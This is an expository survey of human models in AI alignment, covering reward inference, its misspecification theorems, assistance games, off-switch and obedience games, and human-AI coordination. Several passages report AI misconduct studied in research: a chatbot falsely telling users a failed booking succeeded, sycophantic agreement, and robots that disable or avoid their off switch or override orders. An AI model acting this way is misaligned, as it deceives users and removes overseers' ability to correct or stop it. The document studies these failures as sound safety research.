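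Principles make a difference only if they affect training. OpenAI's published principles already discouraged sycophancy when the company released the update. Some well-meaning principles can even encourage sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model on scores from AI judges told to emphasize values such as empathy and supportiveness. It agreed inappropriately 3 percentage points more often than models whose judges were told to play those values down. The researchers chose these values because they were likely to have this effect. Values picked at random sometimes increased inappropriate agreement and sometimes reduced it.

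AI raters can be good at spotting obvious problems. Williams and colleagues used one to filter harmful conversations out of the training data, which often reduced the harm but did not reliably eliminate it. In one task, where the chatbot's attempts to book tickets failed, it had learned to tell users that the booking had succeeded. When trained with the filter, it instead discouraged users from booking, which the filter was less likely to catch. Giving the AI rater written principles did not solve the problem.

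A more accurate judge would reduce sycophancy considerably. Sharma and colleagues had a sycophantic model write thousands of replies to each misconception, then used a judge to select the best one. For the hardest misconceptions, the reward model behind Claude 2 selected a sycophantic reply about 75% of the time. An ideal judge that always ranked truthful replies highest still selected a sycophantic one about 25% of the time, presumably because some sets of replies contained no truthful one. Adding a request for truthful answers to the conversation scored by the reward model also reduced sycophancy, but by much less.

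Training on tasks with checkable answers helps most, where such tasks are available. When Wen and colleagues rewarded their models for true correctness, the models became more accurate and their wrong answers misled people far less often. Their programming experiment, which rewarded programs for passing the two simplest of about 34 tests, also shows the danger of an incomplete check. Much of what people ask a chatbot has no answer that can be checked. OpenAI said it learned from the GPT-4o episode how many people use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which no test can confirm is right.

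## How a wrong human model leads to wrongly inferred goals

People's actions also show what they want, and records of actions are much more plentiful than ratings. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from these records. Steinhardt and Evans write that AI safety researchers, most notably Stuart Russell, have proposed IRL as a way for AI systems to learn human values.

A wrongly inferred reward function may do no harm if the goal is only to copy a skill and the copy works. The error matters more when a system uses that function to decide what is good for the person, especially in situations the person never faced.

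### How the inference works

An IRL program starts with a description of the environment's possible states, the available actions, and the probability $T(s' \mid s, a)$ that taking action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. The description usually also includes a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which is the fraction of its value that a reward keeps for each step of delay. If $\gamma$ is 0.9, a reward of 10 that is one step away is worth 9 now.

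The program also has a record of what a person did, $(s_0, a_0), (s_1, a_1), \ldots, (s_n, a_n)$. For someone parking a car, the states are the car's positions and the actions are movements of the wheel and pedals. The program then uses Bayes' rule to calculate how probable each candidate reward function $R$ is:

$$P(R \mid \text{record}) \propto P(R) \prod_{i=0}^{n} P(a_i \mid s_i, R)$$

$P(R)$ is how plausible $R$ seemed beforehand. All the other terms come from the human model, which gives the probability of each action for someone with reward function $R$. The usual model is Boltzmann rationality, applied to the total discounted reward the person can expect after each action.

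If the human model is fixed, the program can respond to surprising behavior only by changing its estimate of $R$. A mistake about how the person makes decisions therefore becomes a mistake about what they want.

### Impatience that looks like indifference

In a hypothetical example, someone can take a reward of 5 now or wait two steps for a reward of 8. They discount rewards by a factor of 0.7 per step, so the later reward is worth 8 × 0.7² = 3.92 to them now, and they take the 5.

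An IRL program is given the value of the first reward, 5, and has to infer the value of the second, $x$. It assumes that the person chooses perfectly and discounts by 0.95 per step. Since they took the 5, it infers that $x$ × 0.95² is less than 5, so $x$ is less than 5.54. If the program later has to choose between giving the person the second reward and one worth 6, both immediately, it will choose the 6.

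The same kind of error misled the program that observed Alice, the procrastinator with a nine-day deadline. A perfectly rational person would do the task on the first day or never, so the program took her delay as evidence that finishing wasn't worth the effort to her. When she did the task on day nine, the program attributed her behavior on all nine days to random error. Its estimate returned to roughly where it had started, so it had learned almost nothing about how much she cared. An assistant that removed the task from her calendar on day seven would have acted on the estimate when it was badly wrong.

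Steinhardt and Evans think it is reasonable, but not certain, that more detailed data would expose the wrong goal in the example of the 99 days of boring work. Someone studying for an exam probably goes about it differently from someone who enjoys studying, so a program that infers the right goal should predict the details better. But Steinhardt and Evans point out that, based on linguists' theories of grammar, people expected language models with tree-shaped sentence structures to predict text best, and simpler models that used only the preceding words did better.

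The data may also omit the events that explain a person's behavior. Internet companies often have short records of many people, which reveal little about anyone's long-term plans. Even a long record of one person's online activity might include months of reading course notes but not the exam or the job that followed.

### Why behavior cannot separate goals from biases

A program could try to learn the human model from the same behavior it uses to infer goals, rather than have a designer choose the model. Armstrong and Mindermann's *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) is the standard argument that this cannot work without further assumptions. As *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) summarizes the problem, many combinations of a reward function and a "planner", which turns rewards into actions, explain the same behavior, and favoring simple explanations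 is not enough to find the right one.

Suppose, for example, that someone always orders tea instead of coffee.

| Reward function | Planner | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Tea is better | Chooses the best option | Tea |
| Coffee is better | Chooses the worst option | Tea |
| They are equally good | Orders tea out of habit | Tea |

Watching the person order a thousand more times would not help tell these explanations apart. The second is absurd, but it is hardly more complicated than the first, since it only reverses the preference and the planner. Real people have many biases, so the true explanation of their behavior is probably more complicated than any of these. A program that favors simpler explanations would tend to reject it.

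We can dismiss the second explanation because we already know that people don't usually aim for what they like least. Reward inference can therefore still work, but some of its assumptions about people have to come from something other than the observed behavior, and a good fit to that behavior cannot confirm them.

Not knowing what a person believes also makes their goals harder to infer. Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who takes a drug widely known not to work. The person may wrongly believe that it works, may have picked up the wrong pill, or may want its side effects. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies a similar problem for AI agents. Several models of the world can be consistent with what an agent has done, so the paper works out the set of actions the agent might take in new conditions instead of predicting a single one.

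*From Observation to Intervention* (2026) describes a version of this problem for people who learn from feedback. Confirmation bias can make someone learn more from positive feedback than from negative feedback. To an observer who watches without intervening, this person can look the same as an unbiased person whose environment gives feedback on a different scale.

### Options the person never considered

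To infer a person's goals, a program also needs an accurate model of what else the person could have done. Freedman and colleagues, who described the shopper and the flashy peanuts, simulated a person demonstrating routes across grids that contained lava. They varied which routes the person could choose from and which routes the robot's model included. They then measured regret, meaning how much worse the robot did for the person than it would have done with a correct model of the person's real options.

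Median regret was zero for every type of mistake, so a wrong list of options often made no difference to what the robot did. Mean regret was also close to zero when the best route was on both the robot's list and the person's. When only the robot's list included the best route, mean regret was 0.23 if it also contained all of the person's options and 2.06 if some of them were missing. The highest regret in a single case was 24.7.

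The large errors arose when the person's choice was the worst option on the robot's list. Suppose a person has to choose between a route through 9 squares of lava and one through 10, and takes the first. If the robot's list contains only routes with 0, 4 and 9 squares, it will infer that the person likes lava. If the list had included the route with 10 squares, the choice would have been at least some evidence that the person dislikes lava.

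Freedman and colleagues therefore suggest that designers err on the side of listing too many options. But this can also go wrong, as it did when the robot included a packet that the shopper hadn't noticed. In another test, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at a square called the "goal", although stopping elsewhere would have avoided the lava. The robot assumed that the person had considered and rejected the safer route, and the regret was 0.67.

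### Which errors leave the inferred goal intact

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out exactly which mistakes the common human models tolerate. They treat a human model as a function $f$ that turns a reward function into a policy, which gives the probability of each action in each state. The person actually behaves according to a different function, $g$. With unlimited data, the program will find a reward function $R_1$ for which $f(R_1)$ matches the observed policy $g(R_2)$, where $R_2$ is what the person really wants. The model $f$ is robust to this error if

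$$f(R_1) = g(R_2) \;\Rightarrow\; R_1 \equiv R_2$$

for every pair of reward functions. The symbol ≡ means that the two are equivalent, which Skalse and Abate define in two ways. Under the weaker standard, $R_1$ and $R_2$ must have the same best policies. Under the stronger one, they must rank all policies in the same order. The full definition also requires that $f$ work when it is correct and that $g$ never produce behavior that $f$ rules out.

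| Human model | Errors tolerated under the weaker standard | Errors tolerated under the stronger standard |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann rationality | Any, if the best action in each state is still the most likely one | Only a wrong β |
| Perfect optimality | None | None |

A wrong β is harmless here because it only rescales the rewards. If the program's β is three times too high, it infers rewards a third of their true size, so their order doesn't change. But the observer in the earlier example, who assumed a β of 3 instead of 1, made a bad decision by comparing scaled-down rewards with a drawback of 0.5 that came from another source and wasn't scaled down. A wrong β is safe only if the program infers all the rewards it compares from the same behavior.

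The weaker standard allows for many human errors. Someone who takes the best action 60% of the time and otherwise acts at random would still meet it. But it excludes Alice, whose most likely action on most days was to wait, and the Linda problem, in which most people choose the wrong answer.

The optimality model is more fragile because it uses only which actions are best. A Boltzmann model also uses the exact probability of each action. Some differences in these probabilities don't change which action is best, so the person can depart from the model in those ways without harm. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a longer treatment, also concludes that the optimality model tolerates essentially no misspecification.

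### Wrong discounting and wrong dynamics

Neither model is robust to a wrong discount factor or a wrong belief about what actions lead to. Skalse and Abate prove this for a broad class of human models, including all the standard ones. The constructed example below adapts one from their later paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024).

A person can walk straight home, which is worth 1, or go through a park, which takes two steps. Reward functions A and B assign different values to the park.

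| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Walking straight home | 1 | 1 |
| Entering the park | 0 | 90 |
| Leaving the park | 0 | −100 |
| Total for the park if γ = 0.90 | 0 | 90 − 90 = 0 |
| Total for the park if γ = 0.88 | 0 | 90 − 88 = 2 |

Suppose A is correct and the person's discount factor is 0.88, but the program assumes 0.90. Under that assumption, A and B predict the same behavior, so the program might infer B. At the person's actual discount factor, B makes the park the better route, which is the opposite of what they want. A smaller error in the discount factor would require more extreme rewards than 90 and −100 to reverse the order of the routes, but some pair of rewards would do so for any error, however small.

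Wrong dynamics cause similar problems. Suppose a floor is so slippery that a person who tries to go right moves directly right, up and to the right, or down and to the right, with equal probability. One reward function gives 1 for each of these moves. Another gives −1 for moving directly right and 2 for each diagonal move, which also averages 1. Nobody could tell them apart by watching a person on this floor. On a floor that isn't slippery, the first rewards going right and the second penalizes it.

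### How large the errors can be

The 2022 results only show whether two reward functions are equivalent, so they don't distinguish a slight error from a disaster. In the 2024 paper, Skalse and Abate measure the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1. They first remove differences that don't affect how a reward function ranks policies, such as B's canceling rewards when γ is 0.90, and then scale what remains to a standard size. A distance of 0 means that two reward functions rank all policies in the same order, 1 means that they rank them in opposite orders, and about 0.5 means that they are essentially unrelated. When the distance is small, a policy that optimizes one reward function is also guaranteed to do nearly as well as possible on the other.

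Any error in the discount factor or the dynamics, however small, makes it impossible to guarantee that the distance between the inferred and true rewards is below 0.5. Small unexplained differences in behavior rule out even a guarantee below 1 if the human model is continuous, meaning that slightly different rewards produce slightly different behavior, as is the case for Boltzmann rationality.

The simplest case is a person who is nearly indifferent between two options. With β at 1, someone who values tea at 0.02 more than coffee will choose tea 50.5% of the time, and someone with the opposite preference will choose it 49.5% of the time. A change of one percentage point in how often a person chooses tea therefore reverses the inferred preference.

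Skalse and Abate acknowledge that this example isn't very worrying by itself, because such weak preferences seem unlikely. But requiring the reward function to be large doesn't solve the problem. It can be large because it contains rewards that cancel out, like 90 and −100, while the part that affects behavior is still tiny.

Their 2024 paper also states that inference with a Boltzmann model is safe exactly when the person behaves as the model would predict for someone with a slightly different reward function. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes a similar assumption, which covers a demonstrator who is slightly mistaken about a task's goal or whose β differs somewhat from the assumed one. It finds that the learned reward function then works about as well in new environments as the demonstrator does. Procrastination can violate this condition,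 as when Alice behaved like someone with a very different reward function.

All the negative results concern the worst case. One bad pair of reward functions is enough to prevent a guarantee, even if the program would do well with most others. Designers might avoid the problem by excluding implausible reward functions such as B, but they would have to be sure not to exclude the true one.

### When a better model guarantees a better inference

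Hong and colleagues reach a more optimistic conclusion, but they start with a negative result. They measure a human model's error by its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the person's real behavior, which is zero when the two match and grows as the model gives lower probabilities to what the person does. They prove that when actions are continuous, such as how far to turn a wheel, a model with an arbitrarily small divergence can still lead to a very large error in the inferred reward.

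The proof constructs a person whose behavior differs from the model only at the actions in the data. In the paper's example, people with one kind of reward function are a billion times more likely than the model predicts to choose an action within a very narrow range, which contains the only recorded action. Real biases are unlikely to affect only the actions that were recorded.

The positive result assumes that both the person's behavior and the model are strongly log-concave. This means that if we plot the logarithm of an action's probability against the reward parameters $\theta$, the numbers that define the reward function, the curve always bends downward by at least some amount $c$. Intuitively, an action that has become less likely as a reward increases cannot become more likely again as it increases further. For example, someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla will not switch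 to vanilla because chocolate gets better. Under this assumption,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \tilde\theta - \theta^* \rVert^2\right] \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_{s}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^* \,\|\, \tilde\pi)\right]$$

where $\theta^*$ and $\tilde\theta$ are the true and inferred parameters, and $\pi^*$ and $\tilde\pi$ are the person's real policy and the model's. Halving the model's divergence halves the limit on the average squared error. If $c$ is 0.5 and the divergence is 0.01, the average squared error is at most 0.04, which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.2.

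The bound can be very loose. Hong and colleagues also derive a limit on the divergence that a wrong discount factor causes. With five actions, rewards of at most 1, an assumed discount factor of 0.95 and a true one of 0.94, the limit is about 33. A model with that much divergence could assign a probability of 1 in 200 trillion to what the person does. The guarantee that errors shrink as the model improves is more useful than the numerical limits.

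The experiments suggest that errors are usually much smaller than these limits allow. In three grid worlds, a program had to infer the value of a distant goal from the behavior of simulated people who were short-sighted or underestimated how often they would slip. In Lunar Lander, a simple video game, it had to infer where a spacecraft was supposed to land from simulated players who either misjudged the engines or were still learning. In every case, a small error in the human model led to a small error in the inferred reward.

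Hong and colleagues also collected games from ten real people, who tended to underestimate gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate these players, then gradually changed the human model from near-perfect play to this imitation. The inferred landing site became more accurate as the model improved. However, the test moved the model steadily toward a known answer, which designers don't normally have.

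### Why the two sets of theorems are compatible

Hong and colleagues and Skalse and Abate prove results about different measures of error. If the true reward for tea over coffee is 0.01 and the program infers −0.01, Hong and colleagues count an error of only 0.02, while Skalse and Abate count the largest possible error because the program has reversed the person's preference. Skalse and Abate argue that their measure is better because it reflects what would happen if a system optimized the inferred reward.

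Hong and colleagues also assume that only one reward function fits the data best. The walk home violates that assumption, because A and B fit equally well. Moving from A to B also doesn't change the probability of any action, so the curve is flat in that direction, which violates strong log-concavity. Skalse and Abate object that most real problems have this ambiguity and that it is unclear when log-concavity holds. Hong and colleagues acknowledge both limitations and describe a simple navigation task in which log-concavity fails.

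Hong and colleagues inferred a single number in each experiment, so there were no rewards that could cancel each other out. Their optimism is therefore most justified for narrow tasks, where the designer knows what matters and only needs to estimate how much. Skalse and Abate's warnings are more relevant to a program that tries to infer a person's values in general, because it has many more reward functions to choose from.

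### Biases that reveal what people want

If the human model is correct, a biased person's goals can be easier to infer than a rational person's. *Human irrationality* shows this with a simulated driver who is merging into traffic and has one of four possible reward functions. When the driver planned seven steps ahead, they merged between two other cars in much the same way under all four reward functions, so an observer learned almost nothing about which one they had. When the driver planned only three steps ahead, a strong preference for speed made them try to overtake by leaving the road. The observer then gained about half of the information needed to identify the reward function.

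The paper also tested eight types of irrationality in 20 small random environments. With enough data and the right human model, seven of them could make behavior more informative than perfect rationality would. The exception was a bias in how people perceive gains and losses.

The benefit depends on knowing the bias. When a program assumed Boltzmann rationality instead, its inferences were sometimes worse than if it had ignored the behavior and kept its initial beliefs. For instance, a short-sighted person may take a small nearby reward because they haven't considered a larger one further away. The Boltzmann program infers that the larger reward can't be much better.

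An approximate model was often good enough. A program given the type of bias but not its strength usually did better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality, and so did a program that modeled short-sightedness incorrectly. This does not necessarily contradict Skalse and Abate's finding that no error in the discount factor is tolerable, because the program in the random environments had only 64 reward functions to choose from, and the researchers measured its average performance rather than its worst case.

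The researchers simulated the people in these experiments because checking an inference about a real person would require a human model, which might also be wrong.

### Fitting β to biased people

Ghosal and colleagues tested a simpler approach, keeping the Boltzmann formula but estimating β from data. They observed how well people pursued an assigned goal, then used the β that best explained that behavior to infer other goals.

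The method worked well for simulated people who followed the formula. It also helped with some biases that the formula doesn't describe, including short-sightedness and a tendency to focus on the most intense moment of an experience. It didn't help with people who were too optimistic or pessimistic. Even when it helped, the fitted program often did much worse than one with the correct model of the bias.

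The program had trouble identifying the goals of extremely short-sighted people, even though the fitted formula matched their behavior closely and β was stable from one goal to another. Many different goals explained the behavior about equally well.

Overestimating β did more harm than underestimating it. Suppose a person picks the worse of two options whose rewards differ by 1. If β is 1, the program gives this mistake a 27% chance under the true reward function, so it counts only slightly against that function. If β is 5, the chance is 0.7%, and one mistake can make the program reject that function. Skalse and Abate's result that a wrong β is harmless assumes unlimited data, but Ghosal and colleagues' program received only five demonstrations or answers at a time.

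In a study with seven people, fitting β improved inference from demonstrations, which the researchers made difficult with slippery controls. It made little difference to inference from comparisons, which people found easy. The benefit was especially large when the program could choose which kind of evidence to ask for. When β is low, a comparison between two routes can reveal more than a demonstration, because the person has fewer ways to go wrong.

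The study was small, and calibration requires people to adopt an assigned goal as if it were their own. This is feasible in a game but harder with something like career choices. People may also change after calibration. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* notes that earlier work on modeling people's mistakes assumed that people follow a fixed policy.

A single β also poorly describes someone who is reliable on some questions and biased on others. Horter and colleagues propose varying β with context, so that answers count for less when a bias is likely to have affected them. This can reduce the errors caused by questions like the Linda problem, but it doesn't recover the right answer from people who gave the wrong one.

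### What other evidence can add

In recent work, researchers mostly accept that ordinary behavior isn't enough to infer people's goals, and look for additional evidence. *Supervised Reward Inference* proposes collecting behavior on tasks where the reward is known or where people can label it. A program can then learn how behavior relates to rewards without a designer having to write a formula. This approach can capture biases that nobody has named, but it relies on people behaving much as they did on those tasks when their goals are unknown.

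Another option is to observe the same person in different environments. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists extra environments among the ways to narrow down which reward functions fit the observed behavior. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a proof that what a program learns will transfer to new environments if the effects of actions differ enough between the ones it learned from, even if it cannot fully identify the reward function.

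Suppose an experimenter finds that the impatient person who took 5 now over 8 later would accept as little as 3.92 now instead of the later reward when it is two steps away, and as little as 1.92 when it is four steps away. A program that assumes a discount factor of 0.95 would infer a value of 4.34 for the later reward from the first answer and 2.36 from the second. These values contradict each other, so the assumption is wrong. If the program also estimates the discount factor, it correctly infers a factor of 0.7 and a value of 8 from the two answers.

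The experimenter had to change the delay to learn this, because watching the person repeat the original choice would have revealed nothing new. *From Observation to Intervention* likewise contrasts intervention with relying only on passively observed behavior, and links that reliance to feedback loops in recommender systems.

But even this experiment works only if the person discounts by the same factor at every step, which procrastinators like Alice don't do. A hyperbolic discounter who also values the reward at 8, and would accept the same 3.92 at a delay of two steps, would accept about 2.60 at four. The program would then infer a discount factor of 0.81 and a reward value of 5.9 instead of 8. The experimenter could expose the error by testing a third delay.

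## Assistants that plan around a predicted human partner

Unlike a program that infers goals from recorded behavior, an assistant that works alongside someone has to observe and act at the same time, and the person can react to what it does. It needs a model of human behavior to work out what the person wants and to predict their next move so that its own actions fit.

### Assistance games

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot helping a person as a game, now usually called an assistance game. Both players receive the person's reward, but only the person knows the reward function. If the person is making coffee, the robot in this game would try to get coffee for them, whereas a robot that simply adopted their goals would try to get coffee for itself.

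If $\theta$ stands for what the person wants, $s_t$ for the state at step $t$, and $a^H_t$ and $a^R_t$ for the two players' actions, both players are trying to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; \theta)\right]$$

A designer controls only the robot's behavior, so the robot has to predict what the person will do and choose the best response. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) points out that what the robot learns from an action depends on everything it assumes the person might have done instead. For example, an order for tea is no evidence of someone's tastes if they would have ordered tea regardless of what they liked.

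People may also act differently because the robot is learning from them. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and a robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.49 to her and a staple 0.51. On her own, she would make two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that assumes she is acting as if alone learns only that she prefers staples, so it makes 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.02, but the robot infers that she values both about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50.

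### The off-switch game

The same framework suggests why a robot might let a person switch it off. In *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait for the person to allow or stop it. Acting at once stands for anything that bypasses the person, including disabling the switch.

In a constructed example, an action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and switching off is worth 0. The person can tell which kind of action it is but makes the wrong decision with probability $p$. Acting at once is worth 6 − 4 = 2 on average. Waiting is worth

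$$0.6 \times (1-p) \times 10 \;-\; 0.4 \times p \times 10 \;=\; 6 - 10p$$

The robot therefore waits only while it estimates $p$ at less than 0.4.

| True $p$ | Assumed $p$ | Robot's choice | Expected value | Loss from the wrong assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | Waits | 5 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | Acts | 2 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | Waits | 1 | 1 |

Underestimating a careful person loses three units here and raises the chance of a harmful action from 4% to 40%. Overestimating a careless person loses only one unit.

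If the action is good with probability $q$, where $q$ is at least 0.5, the same calculation shows that the robot waits only if $p$ is below $1-q$, that is, only if it expects the person to be wrong less often than it would be. Overconfidence about the action can therefore do the same damage as underestimating the person. A robot that correctly put $p$ at 0.1 but wrongly put $q$ at 0.95 would also act and lose three units. A wrong human model can cause either mistake, because the robot may have inferred $q$ from the person's behavior.

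Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person never errs, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. A robot that is certain of the action's value has reason to wait only if the person is perfectly rational. For people who make random errors, the paper assumes that the robot's estimate of the action's value follows a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. The advantage of waiting is then

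$$\Delta = \sigma^2\, \mathbb{E}[\text{sensitivity}] - |\mu| \Pr(\text{correction})$$

Sensitivity is how much more likely the person is to allow an action as its value rises. The second term is what the robot would lose if the person's corrections were unrelated to the action's value, as a power cut caused by lightning would be.

Robots should not always defer to people. In the paper's counterexample, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch. Making the robot as uncertain as possible doesn't solve the problem either, because it would then be bad at choosing what to propose. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise concludes that with an imperfectly rational person, uncertainty is necessary but not sufficient for the robot to leave its switch alone, as the second row of the table shows.

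Another limitation, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge, is that the person's decision is the robot's only source of information about the goal. A robot with other sources might disable its switch, consult them and then decide for itself.

### Orders that the robot cannot explain

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives an order at every step and can either obey it or do what it infers the person wants. If its model is correct, a robot that acts on its inferences does at least as well on average as one that always obeys, and better if the person sometimes makes mistakes. It also obeys less as it learns, until it follows only correct orders.

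That is a good trade only if the model is correct. Suppose a person can send a delivery robot by routes that take 10, 20 or 30 minutes, and picks the 20-minute one because it avoids a steep hill. If the robot's model of preferences includes only time, it predicts that someone who likes short trips will choose 10 minutes and someone who likes long ones will choose 30. No preference in the model explains choosing 20, so the robot treats the order as a mistake and overrides it.

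In the paper's simulations, robots whose models lacked some of the features people cared about disobeyed too often and could do worse than robots that always obeyed. Robots whose models included irrelevant extra features obeyed more than they needed to, but still outperformed the robots that always obeyed. The researchers therefore recommend including too many features rather than too few.

A wrong β is again harmless if the robot acts on the single reward function that best fits the orders. Averaging over all plausible reward functions works best when the model is correct, but it is more sensitive to a wrong β, because β determines how much weight the robot gives the orders relative to its initial beliefs.

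Milli and colleagues also propose a test for missing features. The robot obeys its first ten orders and checks, for each one, whether it would have followed that order had it been the first. A robot that uses the best-fitting reward function and has the right features should nearly always pass. A robot that fails keeps obeying. In simulations, the test helped robots with missing features and did not hurt the others in the long run.

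Carey (2017) objects in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that such a test works only if the rest of the software is correct. Suppose a bug makes a robot treat a good action and a bad one as the same action. The person always orders the good one, so the robot predicts the orders perfectly and passes the test, but once it is free to choose, it performs the bad one every time.

In Carey's main example, a robot loses its incentive to defer even though its model of the person is accurate. An action is worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability, depending on what the person wants. One robot in ten has a sign error in its reward function, so it calculates the value as 2 or +54. Both values are positive, so this robot has no reason to stop when ordered to shut down. The person loses 50 in 5% of all games, which contributes −2.5 to the average. The person can't gain more than 2 in any game,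 so the expected value is negative whatever orders they give.

If the designers hard-code the robot to obey shutdown orders, the expected value rises to 0.9. But a faulty robot will avoid the situation in which the switch works if it can. Rewarding robots for shutting down is no better, because a large reward makes the working ones shut down too, and a reward that exactly compensates them can fail if avoiding the switch brings even a trivial gain. Carey would prefer a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately, in a system with no incentive to remove it. The paper leaves open how to build one.

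These toy games show that general uncertainty about what people want is not enough to give the robot a reason to defer. The robot has to treat the specific mistake it has made as possible. The games don't show how often such faults would occur.

### Ordinary behavior mistaken for teaching

If people sometimes teach, as in the paperclip example, a robot could learn faster by expecting them to. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) examines what happens when the robot expects teaching from a person who isn't teaching.

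In their example, a robot watches someone cross a park to learn whether walking on the grass is allowed. If it is, someone just crossing the park is equally likely to use the grass or the pavement, but someone teaching the robot always uses the grass to show that it's allowed. Suppose the robot starts at 50% and sees the person use the pavement. It lowers the chance that grass is allowed to one third if it assumes the person is just crossing, but to zero if it assumes the person is teaching. If the person was only walking to work, the second assumption makes the robot rule out the grass without enough evidence.

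Milli and Dragan prove that this mistake is always at least as bad as the opposite one. They rank the four combinations, from best to worst:

1. The person teaches and the robot expects teaching.
2. The person teaches and the robot expects ordinary behavior.
3. The person behaves ordinarily and the robot expects that.
4. The person behaves ordinarily and the robot expects teaching.

When the human teaches, a robot that expects teaching does at least as well as one that takes behavior literally, because it responds optimally to teaching. The literal robot does at least as well with a human who teaches as with one who behaves ordinarily, because teaching is defined as behavior that works no worse than ordinary behavior with that robot. When the human behaves ordinarily, the literal robot does at least as well as the robot that expects teaching, because it responds optimally to ordinary behavior.

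The researchers then used data from 60 people who had moved a character across a grid of colored tiles, some of which deducted points. Some were told that another person would learn from their route and that they would earn that person's points as a bonus. The fourth combination did worse than the second, as the theorem predicts. But the literal robot also did slightly better with people who were trying to teach, although this difference was not statistically significant.

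One reason is that only 70% of the people asked to teach fitted the model of teaching better than the model of ordinary behavior. But when the researchers simulated that mixture, the robot that expected teaching still got 90% of its inferences right and outperformed the literal robot, so real people must have departed from the model in other ways too.

The teaching model also predicted these people's actions better than the literal model did, so better prediction did not guarantee better inference of their goals. Milli and Dragan give a small numerical example in which one human model assigns the observed behavior four times the probability that another does, yet is worse at identifying people's goals. This can happen when a model's extra accuracy is on actions that don't help distinguish one goal from another. A designer who picks the model that best predicts actions may therefore pick one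 that is worse at inferring goals.

### Cooking with people instead of copies

Game-playing programs often learn by playing against copies of themselves, and some have beaten human experts without playing humans in training. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) argues that this works because the games are competitive. In one illustration, a program's predicted payoff in a competitive game is 3, and it gets 7 when its opponent makes a mistake. In a cooperative game its predicted payoff is 8, and it gets 1 when its partner makes a mistake.

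The researchers tested this in a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. Two cooks share a kitchen, put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, and earn 20 points for each soup they serve. The researchers recorded pairs of people playing in five kitchens, with 12 to 17 usable games for each kitchen. They trained one program to imitate the players in half of the recordings and used it as the human model. They used the other half to create a separate simulated person for testing.

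Agents trained with copies of themselves, or with a small population of similar agents, did extremely well with those partners. When paired with the simulated person, they struggled to match a program that only imitated human play. An agent trained with the human model did much better.

The researchers then paired the agents with 60 people recruited online. The agent trained with the human model scored highest in three kitchens and about as well as the best alternative in the other two. Across all five, its advantage was statistically significant over the agents trained with copies (p = 0.01) and with a population (p < 0.01). The advantage was smaller than in simulation, perhaps because real people learned to work around the agents' habits.

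The agent trained with copies of itself had rigid habits. In one kitchen with two pots, it used only the top one and would stand waiting for soup from it while its human partner filled the other. In a ring-shaped kitchen, agents trained this way expected everyone to move in the same direction and kept bumping into people until the people gave way. The agent trained with the human model used both pots and followed its partner's route when carrying onions.

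The assistant did less well in the two kitchens where the human model was poor. In a related test, the planning program did well when it had an exact model of its partner. When it relied on the imitation model but was paired with the slightly different simulated person, it got stuck in loops and often earned little or nothing.

The experiment also assumed that participants would try to cook with the agent. Carroll and colleagues noticed that many players got in its way instead, apparently to see where it would fail. They excluded 41 games that were uncooperative or otherwise unusable. With those games included, the advantage over the agent trained with copies fell just short of significance (p = 0.06).

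The human model may have helped because its unpredictability exposed the agent to more situations, rather than because it was human-like. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely, but later work suggests that variety does matter. In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), 25 people cooked with four agents in the ring-shaped kitchen. Only the agent trained on a deliberately diverse set of conventions scored above 3.25, the average score with an expert human partner.

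Training partners have to vary in what they want as well as how they play. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a player who dislikes onions and picks up only tomatoes. An agent trained only with partners who pursued the game's usual rewards put onions in the player's tomato soup, which made the soup worthless.

### Habits that random error cannot describe

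Boltzmann rationality assumes that each mistake is independent of earlier ones. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) gives the example of someone who could walk to work by a short route, B, but has taken a longer one, A, for four days running. If the model is given a short walk as the person's only goal, it will still predict B on the fifth day, because the person's earlier choices don't affect its prediction.

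Laidlaw and Dragan keep the exponential formula but apply it to whole policies instead of separate choices. A policy $\pi$ is a complete way of behaving, and if $J(\pi)$ is the total reward it can be expected to earn, then

$$P(\pi) \propto \exp(\beta J(\pi))$$

Good policies are still more likely than bad ones, but each person keeps the same policy. Each action is therefore evidence about the next, and the model can update its prediction with Bayes' rule.

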